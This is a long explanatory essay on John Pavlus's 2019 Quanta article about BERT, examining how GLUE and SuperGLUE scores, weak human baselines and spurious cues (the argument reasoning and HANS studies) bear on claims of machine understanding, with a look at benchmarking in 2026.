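# John Pavlus's 2019 Quanta article on BERT, reading benchmarks and machine understanding

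## What does the article say, and how does BERT work?

*Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* is a long article by John Pavlus, whom Quanta Magazine lists as a contributing writer. Quanta published it on 17 October 2019. It is about BERT, a method that Google introduced in October 2018 for training neural networks on text. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called parameters, until the network produces the right outputs. Networks made with BERT had begun to outscore people on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Pavlus asks whether these networks were starting to understand English or only getting better at the test. He concludes that they had learned something real about language but fell well short of full understanding, and that nobody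 yet had a test good enough to settle the matter.

Pavlus begins in 2017, when Sam Bowman, a computational linguist at New York University, thought computers were still poor at understanding written language and wanted measurable evidence. With colleagues he assembled GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which averages scores on nine English tasks about single sentences or pairs of sentences. In one task, a system judges whether a sentence about President Trump landing in Iraq implies that he is on an overseas visit. The systems of the day did badly, and Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) concluded in *GLUE* that solving the benchmark was beyond current methods. Six months later BERT scored 80.5 out of 100, and in 2019 a BERT-based system from Microsoft passed the human baseline, which is the score of a sample of people. Bowman recalls that the reaction was incredulity. Pavlus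 then describes experiments suggesting that BERT had exploited accidental patterns in the questions, and he closes with researchers who want cleaner data and harder tests.

### The Chinese Room and Clever Hans

Pavlus uses the Chinese Room thought experiment without naming its author, the philosopher John Searle. Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* in response to the claim that a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood stories. Given a story about a man who storms out without paying after his hamburger arrives burnt, such a program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story doesn't include that detail.

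Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols purely by their shapes. People outside pass in questions. He follows the rules and passes back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

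One reply Searle heard at Berkeley was that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he would still know no Chinese. A defender can say that the memorised rules form a second system inside the man's head. Searle replies that this second system would know only which squiggle follows which, but the defender denies exactly that, and neither side can easily persuade the other. Twenty-seven commentaries appeared alongside the paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, and the dispute has continued since.

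Pavlus uses Searle's Chinese room mostly as a teaching aid. The rulebooks stand for what a network has learned about language, and training on raw text is like asking the man to write his own rules from the messages that come under the door. This makes the process easy to picture, but it weakens the connection to Searle's argument, in which it doesn't matter how good the rules are or who wrote them. If Searle is right, improving BERT could never bring it closer to understanding, and no benchmark score could be evidence that it had come closer.

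Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was getting the answers from his trainer's unconscious body language. The worry is that BERT similarly relies on spurious cues, which are features of the test items that predict the right answer without bearing on why it is right.

The two stories raise different doubts. Searle's man never gives a wrong answer, so no test can show that he doesn't understand. Hans, however, fails as soon as somebody hides the trainer. All the experimental evidence against BERT in the article is of the Hans kind, which experimenters can check. Searle's objection would still apply to a network that passed every such check.

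### Word embeddings and pretraining

Before 2018, researchers usually gave a network a head start with language by supplying a table of word embeddings, which assigns each word a list of numbers so that related words get similar lists. Tal Linzen, a computational linguist then at Johns Hopkins University, told Pavlus that a network with only this preparation would treat "a man bit the dog" and "a dog bit the man" as the same thing. If the network averages the lists, for example, it gets the same result for both sentences, because they contain the same five words and an average does not depend on their order.

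Linzen's remark is a little too strong as a description of the whole field, though. Wang and colleagues included an averaging system of this sort among their GLUE baselines, but they also ran networks that process the embeddings in sequence and so can tell who bit whom, even though the embedding table itself doesn't encode word order. These networks had no prior training in how words combine, so they had to learn most of that from the labelled examples for each task.

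A network gains experience of language through pretraining. In the simplest form, language modelling, it sees the beginning of a passage and predicts the next word. Myle Ott of Facebook gives the example "George Bush was born in". The text itself contains the answer, so researchers can use billions of words without labelling them. To predict well, the network has to learn a good deal of syntax. Pavlus presents pretraining as a simultaneous discovery by several groups in early 2018, but Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trace the practice of pretraining a whole text-encoding network and then adapting it to a task back to work from 2015.

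### Attention

BERT's networks are transformers, a Google design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The leading networks of the time processed a sentence one word at a time. Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-author, proposed instead using self-attention, which lets every word draw directly on every other word.

Take Pavlus's example, "a dog bites the man", and follow the word "bites". From the numbers that currently represent each word, the network computes three new lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of "bites" with the key of each of the five words by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives five scores. It divides these by the square root of the lists' length, $d_k$, because very large scores make training stall. A function called softmax then turns them into five positive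 weights that sum to one. The new representation of "bites" is the average of the five values under those weights. For all words at once,

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values. If "dog" gets a large weight, the representation of "bites" now carries information about who is biting. Each layer does this several times in parallel, with different learned queries and keys, so that one "head" can link "bites" to its subject while another links it to its object. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers with 16 heads in each.

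Uszkoreit describes the result as treelike, similar to the sentence diagrams children draw at school. This is an interpretation, since the formula gives some weight to every pair of words and does not require the strong links to form a tree. Vaswani and colleagues looked at example sentences and found that many heads appeared to follow grammatical structure, which is suggestive but modest evidence.

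Pavlus also doesn't explain how the transformer keeps track of word order, which matters for Linzen's example of the man and the dog. Attention alone ignores word order, as averaging the embeddings did, because a weighted average is the same however the words are arranged. The transformer therefore adds to each word's numbers a second list that encodes the word's position in the sentence. Without this list, swapping the man and the dog would again make no difference.

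### Predicting a masked word

The third ingredient in the article is bidirectionality. Pavlus writes that BERT's model reads from left to right and from right to left at the same time. His explanation differs from the BERT paper only here. Devlin and colleagues say they use neither a left-to-right nor a right-to-left language model. An earlier system, ELMo, trained one of each and joined the results. BERT has no reading direction, and every layer can use the words on both sides of each word.

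That freedom creates a problem for training. If the network can read in both directions while it predicts each word, it already has access to the answer, at least indirectly through the neighbouring words. BERT solves this by hiding some of the words.

Suppose the training text contains "George Bush was born in Connecticut in 1946", a completed version of Pavlus's example. BERT selects 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, which is about one here, say "born". It replaces that token with a special marker that stands for a blank 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time (giving something like "George Bush was apple in Connecticut in 1946"), and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. The sentence then passes through the layers. By the end, the numbers at the position of the blank combine information from "George Bush was" on the left and "in Connecticut in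 1946" on the right, and an output layer converts them into a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The words on the left could also be followed by "elected", "president" and many others, but the place and year on the right make "born" a far better guess.

The penalty for this prediction is $-\log p(\text{born})$. If the network gave "born" a probability of 0.2, the penalty would be about 1.6; at 0.9 it would be about 0.1. Each training step uses different text and shifts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Training runs for a million steps, which is about 40 passes through 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The random and unchanged words are included because the blank marker never appears after pretraining. Since any visible word could be a replacement, the network has to keep a usable representation of every word.

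BERT is also pretrained to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text or came from somewhere else. The article barely mentions this task.

To test how much bidirectionality helps, Devlin and colleagues retrained their smaller network on the same data with only the left-hand context. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 77.5% on a paraphrase task, but only from 92.6% to 92.1% on judging the sentiment of film reviews. Going from a small network of 3 layers to one of 24 also raised accuracy from 77.9% to 86.6% on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The article's list of three ingredients (a pretrained language model, attention and bidirectionality) therefore understates the contribution of scale, although Pavlus does mention network size and the amount of data later on.

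### Fine-tuning

Pretraining produces a network that fills in blanks. Researchers then fine-tune it for another task by training it further on labelled examples of that task. For natural language inference, they join the two sentences into one input and add a small output layer that gives the probabilities that the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the larger BERT, this layer adds 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 weights to the existing 340 million parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts all of them, but takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

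Bowman calls BERT a recipe for pretraining a network, and Pavlus compares the product to a pie crust that will take any filling. The comparison fits because each task starts with the same pretrained network, which is then tuned separately for that task. BERT's GLUE score therefore combines results from several tuned networks, none of which was tested on every task.

### RoBERTa

Other groups soon modified BERT, and Pavlus highlights RoBERTa, from Facebook and the University of Washington, which briefly took first place on GLUE. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture and its masked-word task. They increased the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes, trained for longer on much bigger batches, and hid different words each time a passage was repeated, whereas BERT had reused the same masks. They also dropped the task of predicting whether one passage follows another.

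Pavlus says that this last task "actually degraded performance", but the evidence is weaker than that and somewhat confusing. Devlin and colleagues had found that BERT did worse without the task. Liu and colleagues found that it did as well or slightly better, and they suspected that the earlier comparison had removed the task but kept an input format designed for it.

Their main finding was that BERT had been badly undertrained. On natural language inference, the improved procedure raised accuracy from BERT's 86.6% to 89.0% using essentially the original text, and more text and training raised it to 90.2%. Even the first step used about three times as many training sequences as BERT's training (batches of 8,000 for 100,000 steps, against 256 for a million). Liu and colleagues remark that such mundane details may matter more than architecture. The result is awkward for anyone who reads a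 rising GLUE score as a series of insights into language, and Linzen told Pavlus that he found papers of this type extremely boring.

### What the researchers thought in 2019

Linzen asked how far the networks really understand language and how far they are "picking up weird tricks that happen to work" on the usual datasets. He had co-written one of the studies that pointed to tricks. Bowman agreed that GLUE's training data contained many shortcuts a powerful network could use, but he did not think they explained everything. He believed BERT had "really learned something substantial about language" but still did not understand English in a comprehensive and robust way. The two positions are compatible and differ mainly in which part of the evidence each man finds more interesting.

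Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, emphasized the data. She wanted benchmarks and training sets with fewer shortcuts, and she was working on algorithms that remove the examples that allow them.

Anna Rogers, a computational linguist at the University of Massachusetts, Lowell, said that after fine-tuning, BERT models a specific task, or even a specific dataset, rather than language in general. Cleaner data would not obviously answer this objection. Pavlus adds that probably no dataset could cover all the odd cases that people handle effortlessly. According to a note under the article, Quanta updated it on 17 October, the day it came out, to clarify Rogers's point. Quanta does not give the earlier wording.

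Her objection fits the procedure, since fine-tuning produces a separate network for each task. It also raises doubt about whether BERT meets the goal of GLUE's creators, who wanted systems whose language processing isn't tied to one task or dataset. But nearly everything a fine-tuned network contains comes from pretraining, which all the tasks share, and a few thousand labelled examples could hardly teach it English from nothing. That seems the best reason to take Bowman's "something substantial" seriously. It does not show that the fine-tuned network uses what it learned in pretraining when a shortcut would also produce the right answer.

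Pavlus's view is closest to Bowman's. His headline declares a victory over humans before raising a doubt, and the line under it credits BERT with a revolution in how machines "understand human language". The article is more careful. Pavlus calls BERT neither a reader nor a sham, and he includes Bowman's point that it is hard to know what would convince us that a network understands, because people can learn to game tests too. Pavlus was blunter in *Y Kant AI Read?* (2019), an issue of his newsletter Curious For A Living published the same day as the article: "BERT can't read. Not really." The article leaves the question open, and Bowman expects researchers to keep devising harder problems and then finding ways to solve them.

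## Did machines really beat humans on the test?

Machines did beat humans on the average score. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that by early July 2019 the best system had scored 88.4 on GLUE, against a human baseline of 87.1. But that baseline came from crowdworkers who had seen 20 practice questions per task, and the system beat them on only four of the nine tasks.

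### What GLUE measures

Wang and colleagues assembled GLUE from existing datasets that researchers already regarded as interesting and hard. In all but one task, the system picks a label. In one task it decides whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another whether a line from a film review is positive. In three more it judges whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. The other four tasks are forms of natural language inference.

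The Quanta Magazine headline uses the phrase "reading test" loosely, since no system taking GLUE has to follow a whole paragraph. Two of the tasks were adapted from reading tests, however. QNLI uses questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, but pairs each question with a single sentence that either contains the answer or doesn't. WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In one example, Mark tells Pete lies about himself, and Pete puts them in his book. The next sentence is "He should have been more truthful", and the reader has to work out that "he" is Mark.

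The average combines different measures and counts every task equally, so it isn't the percentage of questions a system gets right. Most tasks use accuracy, but the grammar task, CoLA, uses a correlation on which uninformed guessing earns zero. WNLI has 146 test questions and QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, has about 391,000, so one WNLI question moves the average roughly as much as 2,700 from QQP.

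Scores rose quickly. The best was about 70 at launch (Pavlus gives 69). OpenAI's GPT, an earlier pretrained transformer, reached 72.8 in June 2018, and BERT reached 80.5 in October. The record was 83.9 in late May 2019 and 88.4 about six weeks later. When Pavlus's article came out, five systems scored above the human baseline, which Bowman and one of his doctoral students had added only in February 2019, after BERT.

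### The people in the baseline

Nangia and Bowman (2019) explain in *Human vs. Muppet* where the 87.1 came from. For each task, workers read short instructions and labelled 20 examples, and they could click a button to see the right answers. They needed at least 65% right to continue, but this was a weak filter because they could change their answers after looking. Those who passed then labelled 500 random test questions per task (145 for WNLI). Five people answered each question, and the majority vote became the human answer.

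So the "human" score comes from the votes of five crowdworkers with very little training. Voting should raise the score by removing individual slips, but the lack of training lowers it, and Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative. On the grammar task, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics doctoral students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. On QQP, the two researchers struggled to write brief instructions that matched the official labels at all, whereas BERT had 364,000 labelled pairs to learn whatever convention lay behind them.

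They tested this explanation by limiting BERT to 1,000 training examples per task. Its average score fell from 80.5 to 70.7, about what the best systems scored when GLUE launched, and it dropped below the crowdworkers on both paraphrase tasks. At least part of its advantage on those two tasks came from familiarity with the labels.

Nangia and Bowman also calculated scores using only the questions on which all five workers agreed, since vague instructions should produce disagreement. On these, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, which widens the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. People overtook BERT on two of the three tasks it had won. The comparison somewhat favors people, though, because picking questions on which people agree also removes many that people find hard.

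### Two tasks that made most of the gap

The following table gives the results from Nangia and Bowman for each task, with the two measures averaged where a task has two.

| Task | What the system judges | Training examples | People | BERT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Grammaticality | 8,500 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 5.9 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 67,000 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 2.9 |
| MRPC | Paraphrase, news | 3,700 | 83.6 | 87.4 | −3.8 |
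| STS-B | Degree of similarity | 7,000 | 92.7 | 87.1 | 5.6 |
| QQP | Paraphrase, Quora questions | 364,000 | 70.0 | 80.7 | −10.7 |
| MNLI | Inference, many genres | 393,000 | 92.4 | 86.3 | 6.1 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 108,000 | 91.2 | 92.7 | −1.5 |
| RTE | Inference, news and Wikipedia | 2,500 | 93.6 | 70.1 | 23.5 |
| WNLI | Inference about pronouns | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 30.8 |

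BERT trailed by 6.6 points overall (6.5 before rounding). The two tasks with the least training data account for nearly all of it:

$$\frac{30.8+23.5}{9}\approx 6.0$$

On the other seven tasks people led by an average of only 0.6 points, because BERT's wins on paraphrase nearly cancelled its losses elsewhere.

Even the WNLI figure is odd. About 65% of the answers in its test set are "does not follow", so a program that always gave that answer would also score 65.1. No system on the leaderboard had beaten this score at the time. Some research groups said that the task must be broken, and many submitted the most common answer for every question. The largest gap in the table is therefore weak evidence of how well BERT handled pronouns.

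RTE is more informative. BERT scored 16 points lower on it than on MNLI, although both are inference tasks and people did about equally well on them. A variant of BERT trained on several tasks together, so that MNLI's 393,000 examples could help with RTE, scored 85.1 on RTE. BERT's lower score was therefore largely due to a shortage of examples rather than a weakness in inference.

BERT was about level with lightly trained people on most of the tasks and far behind them on two. Anyone who saw only the two averages would have concluded that it was moderately worse than people at English.

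In the months before July 2019, researchers used rules of thumb to produce extra training examples for WNLI, and the best score on that task rose from 65.1 to 90.4. Averaged over the test's nine tasks, that 25.3-point gain is worth 2.8 points in the overall score, more than twice the 1.3 points by which the leading system beat the human baseline.

GLUE also came with a handwritten diagnostic set, which tests things like negation and quantifiers and does not count towards the average. One item asks whether never having seen a hummingbird "not flying" implies never having seen a hummingbird. On a scale where 1 is perfect, six language researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of the items. The best systems scored 0.42 in the summer when they passed people on the main score, and they did no better than chance on some phenomena.

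### SuperGLUE

By then Bowman's group had already built a replacement, SuperGLUE. Wang and colleagues kept the two hardest parts of GLUE, RTE and the Winograd sentences, and put out a public call for other tasks. They received about 30 proposals, tried the suitable ones on BERT and on people, and dropped any that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. Several of the final eight tasks require reading a passage, so Quanta's headline would have suited SuperGLUE better than GLUE.

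People scored 89.8 on SuperGLUE, and the best BERT-based system its creators tried scored 71.5. The creators expected the gap to be hard to close, but part of it existed because they had chosen tasks on which people did well and BERT did badly. The benchmark showed where one family of systems was weak in 2019, and developers could work on those weaknesses in the next systems.

Pavlus's article ends with no network yet above the human score. When Pavlus asked what passing that score would prove, Bowman pointed out that doing well on the entrance exams for law and medical school might not make anyone a lawyer or a doctor.

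Machines took 14 months to beat humans on SuperGLUE. Microsoft's DeBERTa, a descendant of BERT with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, according to *DeBERTa* (2020), and a combination of several DeBERTa networks had reached 90.3 by 6 January 2021. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that the win was on average, not on every task, and suggested that SuperGLUE might itself need replacing soon.

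The caution was well founded. The single DeBERTa network beat people on three of the eight tasks. Its 9.1-point lead on MultiRC, a set of questions about short paragraphs, added 1.1 points to its overall average, which was only 0.1 points above the human average. On the other seven tasks, it trailed people by an average of 1.2 points. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculates the results by expressing each score as a fraction of the human score and including the two diagnostic sets. By that measure, DeBERTa was still about 1% below people, mostly because of the diagnostics.

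### Weak human baselines

MultiRC is also one of the tasks where the human score looks doubtful. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, note that people made errors on 18.2% of its true-or-false judgements and that nobody had reported their pay. On another SuperGLUE task, the pay was $3.60 an hour. Systems mostly took the full test, while people answered only a sample of the questions. For BoolQ, a yes-or-no task, people answered 100 of the 3,245 questions. They got 89 right, which gives a standard error of about three points, so a difference of 0.1 in the overall average means very little.

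Some of the official answers are wrong, too. One BoolQ passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. A careful reader who answers no loses a mark, while a system trained on thousands of labels from the same source may have learned patterns that lead it to the official answer, much like the problem of spurious cues.

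Most of these flaws lower the human score, so machines probably passed that score earlier than they would have passed the score of a well-paid and well-briefed group. The progress was still real. The best systems scored about 56% on RTE when GLUE launched, which is close to guessing, and 86.3% in the summer of 2019. One had reached 96.0% by 2023. By then the human baseline had fallen to 23rd place on GLUE and eighth on SuperGLUE.

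In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2022), Raji, Bender and colleagues raise an objection that a better human baseline would not answer. They argue that a finite set of particular tasks cannot stand for "language understanding" in general, and they name GLUE as a benchmark that people treat as if it could. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, and finds that the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Bowman told Pavlus that GLUE was a fair sample of what researchers found interesting, but those topics cover much less than English does. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, but they object to the claims people attach to them.

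### What a ranking can tell

In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, accepts nearly all the usual criticisms of them and asks why they drove progress anyway. He argues that models' rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though their scores do not. The evidence comes mainly from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers built a deliberately different and messier collection called ImageNot, trained the leading network designs on it from scratch, and found that the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

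There is some evidence of this robustness for GLUE too. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke a basic rule by choosing networks' training settings based on their results on the test questions. This inflated scores on three GLUE tasks and two image sets, though often by less than other sources of noise, and the networks' ranking hardly changed.

The 2019 scores are more reliable for comparing systems with each other than for comparing them with people. On GLUE, a system based on ELMo scored 66.5, GPT scored 72.8 and BERT scored about 80, so the conclusion that BERT's kind of pretraining worked better was sound. People, however, took the test under different conditions and with far fewer examples.

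Hardt also warns that when a benchmark combines many tasks, some ways of combining them allow the addition of a weak system to change the order at the top. GLUE's simple average avoids this problem because each system's score is independent of the others. But the ranking then depends on the tasks' scales and equal weights, which is why 146 questions about pronouns mattered so much.

### Benchmarks in 2026

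Bowman's forecast that researchers would keep making harder tests and then solving them has held up well. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) declared the usual kind of test obsolete, meaning text-only questions that are easy to grade and take human experts a few hours at most. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that lasted unusually long but is now saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the top for the test to separate them. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA's hardest subset as a "legacy" test, along with Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro, which is a harder version of an older test. The firm's current set includes a version of Humanity's Last Exam called HLE-Diamond.

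Pavlus returned to the subject in an interview with Hardt, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (16 October 2026). Pavlus calls benchmarks "the rulers of AI, in both senses of the word", because they measure systems and govern what the field does. A poor result on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI research, and ImageNet helped end it in 2012. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable.

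One of the repairs Hardt proposes in his essay is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. Today's models train on much of the internet, and nobody outside the developer knows how much of that data resembled the test. A worse model may score higher because it trained on more data like the test.

Hardt's repair is close to what researchers did with BERT on GLUE, so it faces Anna Rogers's objection that a fine-tuned network models a dataset and not the language. It would make comparisons between models fairer, but it would help less in judging whether any of them understands English, because a model that needs thousands of examples to learn a task arguably shows less understanding than one that needs only the instructions.

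He has no such remedy for models that outperform the people who grade them. Using one model to judge another introduces bias, and when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers. Epoch AI suggests using human institutions that already judge difficult work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. This approach would also remove much of the unfairness in GLUE's human baseline. Epoch AI also sets mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. These problems don't require crowdworkers to establish a human baseline, because the human score starts at zero.

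## Was BERT right for the wrong reasons?

BERT was almost certainly right for the wrong reasons on one test of argument. It had also learned at least one bad rule for natural language inference, the subject of four of GLUE's nine tasks, but that rule can explain only a little of its score there. The evidence comes from two 2019 experiments. The Quanta Magazine article describes the argument experiment at some length and the inference experiment in a few lines, although the argument test isn't part of GLUE.

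### The argument test

In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) built 1,970 questions from readers' comments on New York Times debates. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidates for the warrant, the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim.

In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that all other search engines do redirect to Google, which would leave people no real choice and make Google a harmful monopoly. The wrong warrant always connects the same reason to the opposite claim.

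In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT on the 1,210 training questions. In its best run, BERT answered 77% of the test questions correctly, while people averaged 79.8%. Niven and Kao found this hard to believe. The Google question requires some knowledge of search engines, redirects and monopolies, and nobody had given BERT that knowledge for the task.

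The 77% was the best of 20 runs with different random starting points, and the median was 71.2%. Five of the runs failed to train and stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Words that give the answer away

Niven and Kao looked for spurious cues in the wording of the warrants. A word can help only if it appears in one warrant and not in the other. Suppose this happens in $\alpha$ of the $n$ questions, and the warrant with the word is right in $c$ of them. Then

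$$\text{productivity}=\frac{c}{\alpha},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\alpha}{n}.$$

Productivity measures how reliable the cue is, and coverage measures how often it applies. The strongest single-word cue was "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. This cue probably comes from how Habernal and colleagues collected the warrants. Crowdworkers wrote the wrong warrant first and then changed it as little as possible to make the right one, and adding "not" is an easy way to reverse a sentence.

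This cue is weak by itself. A program that chose the warrant with "not" wherever it could, and guessed elsewhere, would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. On the test questions alone, where the productivity is only 52%, it would score about 52%. If cues explain BERT's 77%, most of its gain over chance must come from other words and combinations of words. Niven and Kao found several other cues, including "is", "are" and "cannot".

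To see how far cues could take BERT, they hid parts of each question and trained it again.

| Input to BERT | Median (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 |
| Warrants only | 67.5 | 71.2 |

Given only the warrants, BERT had no argument to understand, yet it still reached 71%. In the best runs, including the reason added about 4 points and including the claim added about 2. Niven and Kao noted that these gains bring the total to 77%, BERT's best score on the full task, and concluded that cues account for all of its performance.

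That sum is weak evidence. By median score, adding the reason lowers BERT's result by 10 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17, so the same method gives 40% for the full question, when the real median was 71%. Failed runs probably lowered some of the medians, but the best of 20 runs depends partly on luck. With 444 test questions, a score near 75% also has a standard error of about two points, as large as one of the gains in the sum. BERT's 71% without the reason or claim does show that cues were enough for most of its score, but not whether it relied on them when it had the whole argument.

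### The mirrored questions

Niven and Kao tested this with an adversarial test set, with questions built so that a system relying on the suspected cues will fail. They added a copy of each question with the claim negated. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant becomes the one in which all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is right in one version and wrong in the other, so its wording no longer predicts whether it is right. A network that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant both times and get exactly half of the questions right.

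BERT averaged 50.4% on this set, with a best run of 53.3%. This is much stronger evidence than the sum, because a network that followed the arguments even some of the time should have done better.

However, the result only shows what BERT learned from this data, not what it could learn. Niven and Kao first wrote that they had trained BERT on negated claims, but they corrected this on their code page. They had trained it on the original claims, plus extra copies with the two warrants swapped. Swapping the warrants leaves the cues in them, so BERT could still do well in training without attending to the claim. BERT might have learned something different from a larger training set in which the cues didn't work. There is a little evidence against this, since Habernal and colleagues had added mirrored questions to the training of simpler networks, which then did no better than guessing. But those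 networks had no pretraining like BERT's, and the training set was still tiny.

Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension", which seems about right for the networks they trained. They also found that BERT relied on "not" less than the weaker networks did, because it had learned when other cues were more useful. A stronger network can therefore be better at finding shortcuts, which makes its high scores harder to interpret.

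### What Pavlus says about the experiment

Pavlus gets the main finding right but several details wrong. He writes that BERT's score fell after the patterns "were scrubbed from the data", but Niven and Kao balanced the patterns by adding questions and removed nothing. The fall he reports, from 77 to 53, is between the best runs, although the medians fell by nearly as much, from 71 to 50.

Pavlus also says that choosing the warrant with "not" gave the right answer 61% of the time, without mentioning that this strategy applies to only 64% of the questions. His human score of 80 for "an untrained person" repeats a mistake in Niven and Kao's paper. The 79.8% that Habernal and colleagues reported is the average for all 173 participants, some of whom had training in logic or argumentation. Those with extensive training averaged 90.9%.

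Pavlus's example is more misleading. The claim is that smoking causes cancer, the reason is that scientific studies have shown a link, and the two possible warrants are that such studies are credible and that they are expensive. The wrong warrant should make the reason support the opposite claim, as "scientific studies are usually mistaken" would, but the expense of studies doesn't suggest that smoking is harmless. Pavlus's version makes the task look much easier than it is, because a reader only has to reject an irrelevant remark. It also wouldn't work in the mirrored test, because negating the claim wouldn't make "expensive" the right answer.

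### Three bad rules for inference

Tal Linzen's study is closer to GLUE. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined networks trained on MNLI, the largest of GLUE's inference tasks. They suspected that these networks used three heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what a sentence implies, so they built a test set called HANS, a nod to the horse Clever Hans. The table lists each heuristic, a sentence pair it gets wrong, and BERT's accuracy on HANS.

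| Heuristic | A sentence supposedly implies... | Pair where this fails | BERT where the rule works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

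In MNLI, these rules usually work. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. About half the exceptions have a negation only in the first sentence, so a network could learn another shortcut for those cases and still use the rule.

HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. The heuristic gives the right answer in half of them. McCoy and colleagues paired nouns and verbs plausibly and chose verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so odd content or unfamiliar verbs can't easily explain a failure.

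They tested BERT and three older networks. Accuracy was mostly below 10% where the heuristics mislead. BERT did better than that on two of the three heuristics, but guessing would have scored 50%. Scores so far below chance suggest that the networks were consistently applying a wrong rule rather than being confused. BERT scored 0% when the second sentence swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". This is the same kind of mistake as in Linzen's example of the man and the dog, although BERT does have information about word order.

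HANS is hard for people too. McCoy and colleagues discarded more than half of their crowdworkers for failing simple control questions, and the rest still averaged only 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in Nangia and Bowman's study. Three linguists averaged 97%. BERT's overall accuracy was about 55%, so the gap between BERT and the crowdworkers is smaller than the table suggests. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), while nearly all of BERT's mistakes were answering yes when the right answer was no. The crowdworkers were probably making slips or misreading hard sentences rather than following the heuristics.

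HANS doesn't show how BERT got its 84% on MNLI, though. In about 2,400 of MNLI's 393,000 training examples, or 0.6%, the first sentence contains every word of the second. If the test questions are similar, the strict rule applies to very few of them. BERT may also use a looser rule, such as answering yes when most of the words match. That could explain more of the score, but HANS doesn't measure it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that invalid heuristics may explain the high scores, and Pavlus repeats this for "certain GLUE tasks". The experiment covers one GLUE task, and it is better evidence of a serious gap in what BERT learned there than of how BERT got its score.

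### Retraining BERT

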